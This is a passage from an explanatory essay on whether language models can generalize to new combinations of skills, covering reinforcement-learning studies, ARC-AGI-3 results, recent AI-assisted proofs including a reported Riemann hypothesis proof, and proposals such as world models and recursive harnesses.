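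Yuan and colleagues point out that the model in *OMEGA* never practiced combinations, and their own model also failed when it practiced only single functions. The small gains in *OMEGA* are therefore weak evidence of what practice on combinations could do. However, string functions run one after another, while Sun and colleagues chose problems that require more than applying one skill and then the other. Success with chains may not carry over to such problems.

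How the parts fit together affects difficulty even when the parts are the same. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked which kinds of Countdown solution a model learned. The model learned balanced expressions, such as (20 − 2) × (3 + 4), before lopsided ones, and had lasting trouble with those nested to the right, such as 20 − (2 × (3 + 4)). But it solved larger problems and some arrangements it had not practiced.

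*Composition Collapse*, the study with the telephone question, gives the clearest evidence that training methods differ in their effects. Of its three models, the one that never failed to join two facts was trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers, and the one that failed most often was trained to imitate written reasoning. The models also differed in other ways, so Yu and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each of three methods on the same questions.

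Even when it knew every fact, the original model failed 70% of the time on a group of questions that mostly involved four facts and sometimes seven. Reinforcement learning lowered the failure rate to 25%. Training on the right answers alone lowered it only to 64%, and training on written reasoning raised it to 77%. The model's knowledge of the separate facts hardly changed.

The gains depended heavily on the length of the practice questions. The table shows failure rates for the original model and for two versions trained with equally intensive reinforcement learning. The last three columns include some questions with up to three more facts than the column heading indicates.

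| Number of facts in practice questions | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 12% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0% | 8.5% | 28% | 72% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0% | 8% | 21% | 36% |

Training on questions with up to six facts barely helped with eight-fact questions, although training on eight-fact questions helped a lot. This is less encouraging than the string experiment, where training on pairs improved accuracy on chains of three and four. The samples are small, and the models could write only a few sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it corrected 70–75% of its failures on the longer questions, and the failure rate no longer rose steadily with the number of facts.

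### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has. Their main evidence comes from giving the model many attempts at each problem without reinforcement learning. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed in 1,000. In several studies, the advantage of models trained with reinforcement learning shrank as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that the original models could already find the answers.

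Yuan and colleagues saw this on easy problems but the opposite on hard ones. On chains of five functions, the model that had practiced on pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. They argue that earlier studies used problems the original models could already solve, so there was little new to learn. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe reached a similar conclusion in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026), using a transformer whose pre-training data they knew completely. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts, while rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then stalled.

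Two other studies at least partly disagree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further, concluding that supervised training creates the ability and reinforcement learning can't extend it to longer combinations. In their tests on small programs, a handful of examples that a model couldn't solve by a shortcut was enough to create the ability, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

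The results may conflict partly because the models started with different abilities. Kong and colleagues show that if a share p of attempts includes a useful step, and that step raises the chance of success by Δ, training reinforces the step in proportion to p(1 − p)Δ. If the model never takes the step, p is zero and training doesn't reinforce it. Yuan and colleagues' model had already been trained extensively at Meta and solved a few of the three-function problems before practicing on pairs, so it may have had the initial ability that *Select and Improve* found necessary. Differences in initial ability don't explain why Ma and Anand saw no extension to longer combinations when the other groups did.

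Whether the ability was new or hidden matters less for the counting argument. A model that goes from solving a combination once in a thousand attempts to once in three, without training on that combination, has improved either way.

### Work that no program can grade

In all of these experiments, a program could determine the right answer. Computers can also check formal proofs, which has helped AI produce new results in research mathematics, but they can't grade the work in most jobs this way.

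Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months there, argues that this is why language models remain uneven. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Ho thinks models generalize poorly and existing datasets barely cover most economically important skills. Much of this work depends on context that is hard to build into a graded exercise. Even with a record of an expert doing a job well, it is hard to tell whether a different approach would have succeeded. Reinforcement learning requires that information because it has to score attempts that differ from the expert's.

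Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting targeted data in the coming years. He has a stake in this prediction because he is starting a business to sell such datasets. He also holds about $700,000 of OpenAI equity, which he considers overvalued (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). One of his examples is complex bioinformatics analysis, where GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading model, succeeded only about 30% of the time. His argument differs from the counting argument because he thinks the right data would help but is scarce and expensive to produce.

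Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that models are becoming more specialized. Hunt thinks programming and advanced mathematics keep improving because they offer clear rewards and plentiful data, while writing quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Hunt is only about 40% confident of this and accepts that technical advances could prove it wrong, such as combining specialized models into a more general system.

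The transfer from strings to Countdown is some evidence against Hunt's view, since practice in one domain improved performance in another. But a program can check both tasks, and the model had already learned the basic skills for each. It is much harder to measure whether practice on checkable problems also improves work such as managing a project or advising a client, because a program can't easily check that work, which also makes it hard to train.

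## Current systems on unfamiliar problems

Training on generated problems makes it harder to tell whether a test problem is new to a model. A developer may train a model on a million puzzles of one type without including the exact puzzles in a test, but the model will have seen thousands that closely resemble them. What we can learn from a test about the newest systems therefore depends on how well it guards against such training.

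### Why fixed tests mislead

In 2022, image generators could draw every part of a scene and still combine them wrongly. When people asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI would master such compositions by June 2025. He sets out the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). There were five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten tries.

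In June 2022, the best model satisfied none of the five prompts. Outside raters credited Google's Imagen with one that September and DALL-E 3 with two in January 2024. In June 2025, GPT-4o satisfied all five on the first try, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

The bet's terms were lenient. A model that gets one picture in ten right has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries at a given prompt, and therefore a 77% chance of winning the bet. Five first-try successes are better evidence, although a model that is right 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving them.

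Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the result showed mastery of composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained for them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. GPT-4o also failed on a harder prompt Alexander wrote, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key in its mouth.

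Nobody has shown that developers trained on the five prompts. Marcus also went looking for failures, so his examples prove that failures exist but not how common they are. He predicted that they will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Willison (2026) posted an April 2026 picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, but one good picture can't settle whether that prediction is right. Prompts chosen at random after a model's training has finished would be a fairer test than either man's list.

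There is some direct evidence that models draw on earlier practice during a test. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The test puzzles are private. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how Gemini 3 reasoned about a puzzle it received as a grid of numbers. The model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's color code, though the prompt didn't mention that code.

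The foundation believes that leading models were trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. The color code shows that Gemini 3's training data included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much this raised the model's score.

Rewording test problems makes it harder for models to rely on memorized answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from a popular test into templates and generated new versions with other names and numbers. Models generally did worse on these, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered their accuracy further. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks like this cut one small model's accuracy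 by about 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, got about 93% of the ordinary reworded problems right and 77% of those with irrelevant remarks.

Those scores are from 2024. Models that now prove open conjectures are very unlikely to do worse when names and numbers change, although this is inferred from their work on harder problems rather than measured. We can be less confident that irrelevant remarks no longer affect them. A high score would also mean less today than it did in 2024, because a program that fills in templates can produce training problems as easily as test problems.

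### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty, at least for complete solutions, because no training set contains a proof that nobody has found. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step by computer, also remove the doubts about generous grading that affected *Skill-Mix*.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

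Seven weeks later OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Fast algorithms have existed since 1979, but the known guarantees on their running time depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. OpenAI's model found a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means that the number of arithmetic steps is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however long the numbers are.

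The other result concerns the shape that the constraints define, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The simplex method, the classic way to solve these problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path always connects any two corners, "short" again meaning at most polynomial in the problem's size. OpenAI's disproof, which was verified in Lean, shows that in some solids the shortest path between two corners is much longer. A method that only follows the edges therefore can't be fast from every starting corner, so the new algorithm must work differently.

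These results are strong evidence against any claim that current systems can only repeat or lightly edit what they have seen. They are weaker evidence that the systems are reliable, because when a checker can reject wrong proofs, people see only the successes, and a system that only occasionally finds a right proof is still very useful.

### What the Riemann proof combines

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge's description of the work identifies some of the ideas in the proof.

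The starting point was a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov proved a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers, where the problem reduces to counting the solutions of certain equations. His method builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts m times, there are at most D/m solutions.

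The method checks that the zeros repeat by taking derivatives, which have no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this step with a chain of theta lifts, a known way to turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge's timeline also lists determinants and divisibility calculations.

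A person chose the general approach and found the substitute for calculus, but Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Alpöge admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

The proof is also an extremely long chain of steps. Its Lean code has 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Constant checking makes a proof this long practical, as voting on each move did for long Tower of Hanoi solutions.

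### Recombination or new ideas

Mathematicians have known about Stepanov's method and theta lifts for decades, but using a long chain of theta lifts in place of a derivative was new. Whether to call that a new idea or a new combination of old ones is partly a matter of taste, and mathematicians' comments on the recent results don't settle it.

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, according to number theorist Hector Pasten, a proof people could understand would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Such a proof would be a combination, but a very deep one. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved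 math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The model's proof evidently contained a method that experts could learn from and had not already been using in this way.

In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, said that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes". About a year earlier, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said that AI really struggled outside the literature in its training data, in IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*, published after the 2025 Olympiad medals. A month before the Riemann proof, Tao still thought that people and AI together might not find one until 2050. In an October 2026 lecture, he raised a different objection, that solving problems is only a means to wider ends and that optimizing for it blindly now harms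 mathematics.

The ARC test organizers interpret the achievement more narrowly, as showing that leading systems can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They are designing a test of whether AI can create new ideas.

Which side is right matters little for compositional reasoning, though. If a proof only recombines known ideas, the system has still succeeded at a combination nobody had made before. According to the counting argument, more data can't make that ability reliable. Creating a new basic concept would be a further achievement, but none of the experiments in the earlier sections required it.

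### ARC-AGI-3

In spring 2026, the strongest evidence against current systems came from ARC-AGI-3. It replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them hidden. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid numbers, letters and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

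The designers wanted the difficulty to come from composition. The first level of each game teaches its basic mechanics, and later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier. To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the two games probably had too much in common.

The score for each level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model takes. The score is capped so that one very efficient level doesn't distort the average, and later levels have more weight. A model that finishes every level in twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, so a low score can reflect inefficient play as well as failure.

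The scores at launch were too low for that to matter much. Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. If every game had five levels, as in the foundation's example, a model would average about 0.5% by clearing the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed and no other levels.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. For many games, six or more did. An average person would not finish all 135, but the models still did much worse than people.

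ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how these two models failed, with scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers went through 160 recorded games and reasoning traces, using AI tools for the first pass and checking the findings by hand. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked it into a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never rotated the container before pouring, so it scored zero. This is close to a pure failure of composition, since the model knew what each action did but didn't combine them.

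The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. A model could also clear a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, which happened to work there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept applying the same assumption and never recovered. The first level was consistent with both the false rule and the correct one, much as a finite training set can fit both a shortcut and the right rule.

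The newest models have nearly closed this gap. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. In September, GPT-6 Astra already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan moves, which the earlier models had failed to do.

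Other recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.8% on the same tests in July. Success on the older puzzles, whose format had been public for years, carried over poorly to an unfamiliar format. This gives some support to Marcus's warning about fixed tests, even though the leading models have since mastered the new format too.

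### What caused the gains

The newest systems are trained with more data, more computation and far more reinforcement learning than those of 2022. They also produce longer reasoning before answering, and often have tools such as a proof checker. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly separate the effects of these changes, because ARC Prize and OpenAI have tested the same models under different conditions.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the alternative, the software also keeps the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the record gets long. The table covers OpenAI's models.

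| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they weren't made for the test and every customer can use them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%.

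Each row compares the same model with the same training data, so training data can't explain the difference within a row. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose almost fivefold when it retained its own reasoning. More thinking also raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The extra thinking made the test cheaper because the model needed fewer moves.

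Scores in the same column come from roughly the same setup, but nearly everything else may have changed between them. OpenAI's standard score rose from 0.2% to 70.3% in eight months, and the company hasn't published enough about its training to show how much of the gain came from data, size or reinforcement learning. The foundation reports that base models, which are pre-trained but don't reason at length before answering, still did poorly in March 2026 even on the first version of ARC-AGI. If so, more text alone was not enough to solve puzzles that thinking models now solve almost perfectly.

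Targeted practice is another possible cause. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, up from the previous record of 7.8%. It was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

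Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt is right that one game is weak evidence, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Detailed results on many unfamiliar games would settle the question.

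The hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so even a model that has practiced on similar games must work out rules it hasn't practiced to score 100%, unless some of the hidden games have leaked. But if models did practice this way, their later scores would be evidence for generated practice with checked answers, which is only one of the things people mean by more data.

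Human help can also be mistaken for a model's ability. Researchers at Duke studied three of the public games, then wrote instructions and supporting software. On a variant of one game, this help raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it. In the first case, the model could evidently carry out a strategy it had failed to find, as small models could when people supplied the method for the Tower of Hanoi. The Riemann proof raises a similar problem, because Alpöge steered the work for weeks.

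Models don't always need to be large to make progress on these puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 competition winner used 4 billion parameters and scored 24% on the private puzzles. Both systems specialize in one kind of puzzle, so their results show what good design can achieve on such puzzles but not how to build a general reasoner.

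The successes show that systems built on language models can solve some unfamiliar combinations. They don't show that collecting more data could ever be enough, because developers did much more than collect data. Critics of scaling can point out that the largest gains came after developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, though its defenders can answer that generated practice problems are data too. To separate the causes, a laboratory would have to train large models that differ in only one respect, such as the variety of combinations in their training data, and test them with equal thinking time. Researchers have done this with toy networks, but no developer has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

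### Problems the systems left unsolved

OpenAI's model produced neither a solution nor reported progress on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, so it fails the strictest of the three standards, reliability on every problem. It did very well by the standard of matching people on the same problems, since mathematicians had solved none of them.

The unsolved problems provide much less evidence about composition. In most of the earlier experiments, the researchers knew which skills a question needed and could check that the model had each one. Nobody knows which skills an open problem needs. The model may have known every necessary idea and failed to combine them, or the solution may need an idea that doesn't exist yet. Some of the conjectures may have no proof. Most problems also got only one prompt, so a second attempt or a better starting point might have been enough.

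Researchers can use a later solution to distinguish these explanations. In October, OpenAI's results included progress on the Riemann hypothesis but no proof, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. A proof followed six weeks later, and at least two of its main ingredients were decades old. OpenAI's model had very probably been trained on text about both. Its failure therefore looks at least partly like a failure to combine known ideas, although every mathematician since 1969 had failed in the same way. As people and machines solve more of the problems on the list, researchers could count how many solutions needed only methods that the October model could already use individually.

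## Proposals to change the model's structure

Some researchers think better data will never be enough, because the ability to combine ideas has to come from a model's structure or the way it learns. They can accept Redhardt and colleagues' proof that ordinary networks can represent huge families of combined tasks, but they claim that training on examples won't reliably find those solutions unless something else pushes the network towards them.

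### A separate model of the world

Bengio and Hu propose using separate models to store knowledge and to compute answers from it, because they think a single network is badly suited to doing both. In Go, for example, a compact model can hold the rules, but playing at champion level takes a very large network because the rules allow so many games.

They would separate the jobs in two steps:

1. Learn a compact world model from real data. This can itself be a neural network, one that scores how well an answer fits a question.
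2. Generate questions and train a large network to give answers that the world model scores highly. The supply of questions is limited only by computing power, so even a very large network should not overfit.

These proposals would still scale up the model, but only the part that finds answers. Reinforcement learning on generated problems already resembles the second step. The program that ran the string functions in those experiments was in effect a compact, perfectly accurate world model, but people had written it.

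Learning such a model from data is harder. The network that predicted orbits, for example, did so without learning Newton's law. If the world model is wrong, the answering network will learn its mistakes. As a partial solution, Bengio and Hu propose tracking several world models that fit the data and collecting more data where the models are uncertain. That could expose a shortcut before the large network learns it. Their post proposes a research program and doesn't test whether a separated system handles new combinations better than a single network.

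### LeCun and Sutskever on scaling

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found the company AMI, also wants a world model but is more dismissive of language models. Before leaving, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he grants language models are becoming very good at writing code.

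LeCun's alternative learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. For a video of a ball rolling off a table, it would predict that the ball falls and ignore the pattern of the carpet. Transformer reports that a robot using one such model moved objects it had never seen before, which is a simple kind of new combination. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) says that LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small, "well-fed" model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If the small model's training data explains part of its advantage, the result supports better data as well as a different design.

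Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, blames the training method. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student who did very well after 100 hours.

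Sutskever hasn't given up on neural networks. When Patel questioned whether a network could learn to judge half-finished work, he replied that there is "nothing deep learning can't do". His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $7 billion by late August 2026, but its work remained a mystery, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

### An ordinary network with practice at composing

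Lake and Baroni's network matched people on a test with invented words. It was a standard transformer with only 1.4 million parameters, trained in a different way, so its success is evidence against the idea that composition needs a special structure.

In each practice task, the network saw up to 14 examples, such as "dax" for a red circle, "dax fep" for three red circles and "zup" for a yellow circle. It then had to interpret phrases such as "zup fep", although "zup" had appeared only by itself. The meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to infer them from the examples rather than memorize them. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test.

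When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the network got 77.8% right and people got 72.5%. However, Lake and Baroni had built some of this similarity into the training by mixing in typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them. In its best run, the network got every question right when they took its most probable answers.

The method also fixed the best-known failure on SCAN. A standard transformer got 99.3% of the new combinations with "jump" wrong. After training in which the words' meanings kept changing, the same kind of transformer got only 0.2% wrong. But it failed all of the longer commands, as well as three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in another test.

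Later critics showed that the network's ability depends closely on its practice. The practice rules always produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network could learn a word meaning "repeat three times" but not one meaning "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practiced on shorter and longer rules.

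Irrelevant details also affected the original network's accuracy. On one expression, it was right 62% of the time when the new word stood for green and 16% when it stood for yellow. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* also reports that 179 of the 200 tasks used to check the network during training had the same set of operations as some practice task, if we ignore which word names which operation. Some of the network's success could therefore come from remembered patterns.

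*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) replies that although the network generalizes only to tasks like those it practiced, within each task it does combine words in ways it hasn't seen. Human composition might likewise be an ability to learn that comes from earlier learning. Lake and Baroni similarly point out that children get better at learning words as they grow and need years of schooling to master mathematics and logic.

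The critics seem right that the network's ability is narrow, but this does little to support building structure into the model, because the transformer's performance on "jump" changed completely when its training did. It is less clear whether any training could be broad enough. The people in the experiment had no special training for the task, and Goodale and Mascarenhas fully expect that those people could fill in the missing "repeat four times".

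### A program around the model

Another approach changes the network's input but not its design. Developers run language models inside a harness, a program that chooses the input for each call to the model and carries out the model's actions. Many harnesses give the model its whole history before each action. As the history grows, it becomes less like anything in the training data, even if each step is easy.

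Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model. Suppose the task is to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place:

1. The harness stores the questions outside the model, and the main call looks only at small parts of them.
2. The main call writes a program that splits the questions into batches of 50 and sends each batch to a fresh call of the model.
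3. Each fresh call labels 50 questions, which it can do reliably.
4. The program adds up the results.

With 80,000 questions, the main call can write the same program, and it runs for longer. The whole task is new, but every call gets a familiar kind of input. People had to work out how to split up the million-move Tower of Hanoi, whereas here the model learns how to split the task.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Inside the harness, scores on the long versions rose along with scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short versions better but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped when the model was trained on one subject and tested on another that called for the same strategy, such as training on matching texts by writing style and testing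 on matching mathematics problems.

They next tried eight harder benchmarks with two models. The table shows average scores.

| Setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| In the harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Plus imitation of solutions to synthetic tasks | not reported | 58.5 |

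The harness alone helped the stronger model a lot but made the weaker one worse, so structure is useful only if the model can use it. The stronger model learned little from the short tasks that carried over to the benchmarks, because the benchmarks required other ways of splitting a problem.

Practice that targeted the benchmarks helped more than the other kinds of training. Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a program that could solve them, and created artificial tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Training on these tasks taught the model strategies chosen with the test in mind, so the result doesn't show that a harness can find the right split for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

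A final experiment joined four tasks, with each correct answer unlocking the next. The trained model solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it would solve all four about 90% of the time if errors were independent. When it worked through them in one continuous history, it solved all four 55.2% of the time. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the score of the original Qwen3.8-27B, which had learned the individual tasks less well, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

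### Syllogisms and the limits of learning from data

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim for built-in structure. It considers syllogisms, such as "some lawyers are presidents, no presidents are scientists, so some lawyers are not scientists". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. To reach the symbolic level, a system must recognize every valid form and give a counterexample to every invalid one.

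Dong and colleagues see two obstacles, one of which is that examples can't distinguish all the valid forms of syllogism. If all A are B and all B are C, then both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow. A language model's probabilities for the next word add up to 100%, so it can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%.

This is true but doesn't prevent correct reasoning. A model is right whichever word it chooses, and it can accept both conclusions if asked about each separately.

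The other obstacle is a conflict between perception and logic. Recognizing objects often means filling in missing parts, but a logical conclusion must not add anything to the premises. The clearest example is Euler Net, a network that reads premises as pictures of overlapping circles. Shown two pictures that each contained only a green circle, it could conclude that the blue circle contained the red one.

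Euler Net's accuracy was 99.8% on its standard test but 56% on randomly drawn circles. The researchers repeatedly added its mistakes to the training data, and accuracy peaked at 97.8%. On a new set that covered all the valid forms, it got eight forms completely right but averaged 76%. They also taught it to reject pictures with a missing circle, then showed it half circles, which it sometimes completed and sometimes ignored. They argue that this retraining would never end, because each new category of bad input creates another.

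This is the counting argument again, and it has the same weakness. The short rule "reject any circle with a gap" covers every case. The experiments show that Euler Net didn't learn this rule, but they don't rule out that another network could.

The tests of GPT-5 give even less support for a permanent limit. GPT-5 judged 98% to 100% of the 256 forms correctly, depending on the wording, and both judged and explained 90% to 93% correctly. In the group's earlier tests, the best scores with correct explanations were 46.9% for GPT-3.5 and 82.4% for GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues argue that learning stops once accuracy reaches 100%, even if some explanations are wrong. But developers can also train a model on whether its explanations are correct.

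A syllogism can be split into smaller steps, contrary to Dong and colleagues, who say that writing out steps doesn't help with syllogisms because each is a single step. Given "all A are B" and "no B are C", a model can list the possible kinds of A, cross out those that aren't B, then cross out those that are both B and C. The only kind left is B but not C, so no A are C. Dong and colleagues' experiments can't show that written steps are useless, because they did not compare GPT-5's results with and without them.

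The conclusion doesn't extend to models that call a solver either. The researchers acknowledge that syllogisms are straightforward for symbolic programs. A model that calls such a program only has to translate the sentences correctly, because the program does the logic without error. Learned translation can still fail, so the combined system isn't perfectly reliable. None of the four experiments tested this arrangement.

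One proposal represents each term in a syllogism as a sphere and looks for an arrangement that fits the premises but contradicts the conclusion. If none exists, the conclusion follows. The method needs no training data. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports that a design for one kind of syllogism also worked on 15 others without adjustment, whereas Euler Net lost its ability to do classic syllogisms when it learned a new kind. However, people must first find a suitable geometry for the problem.

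### The case for general methods

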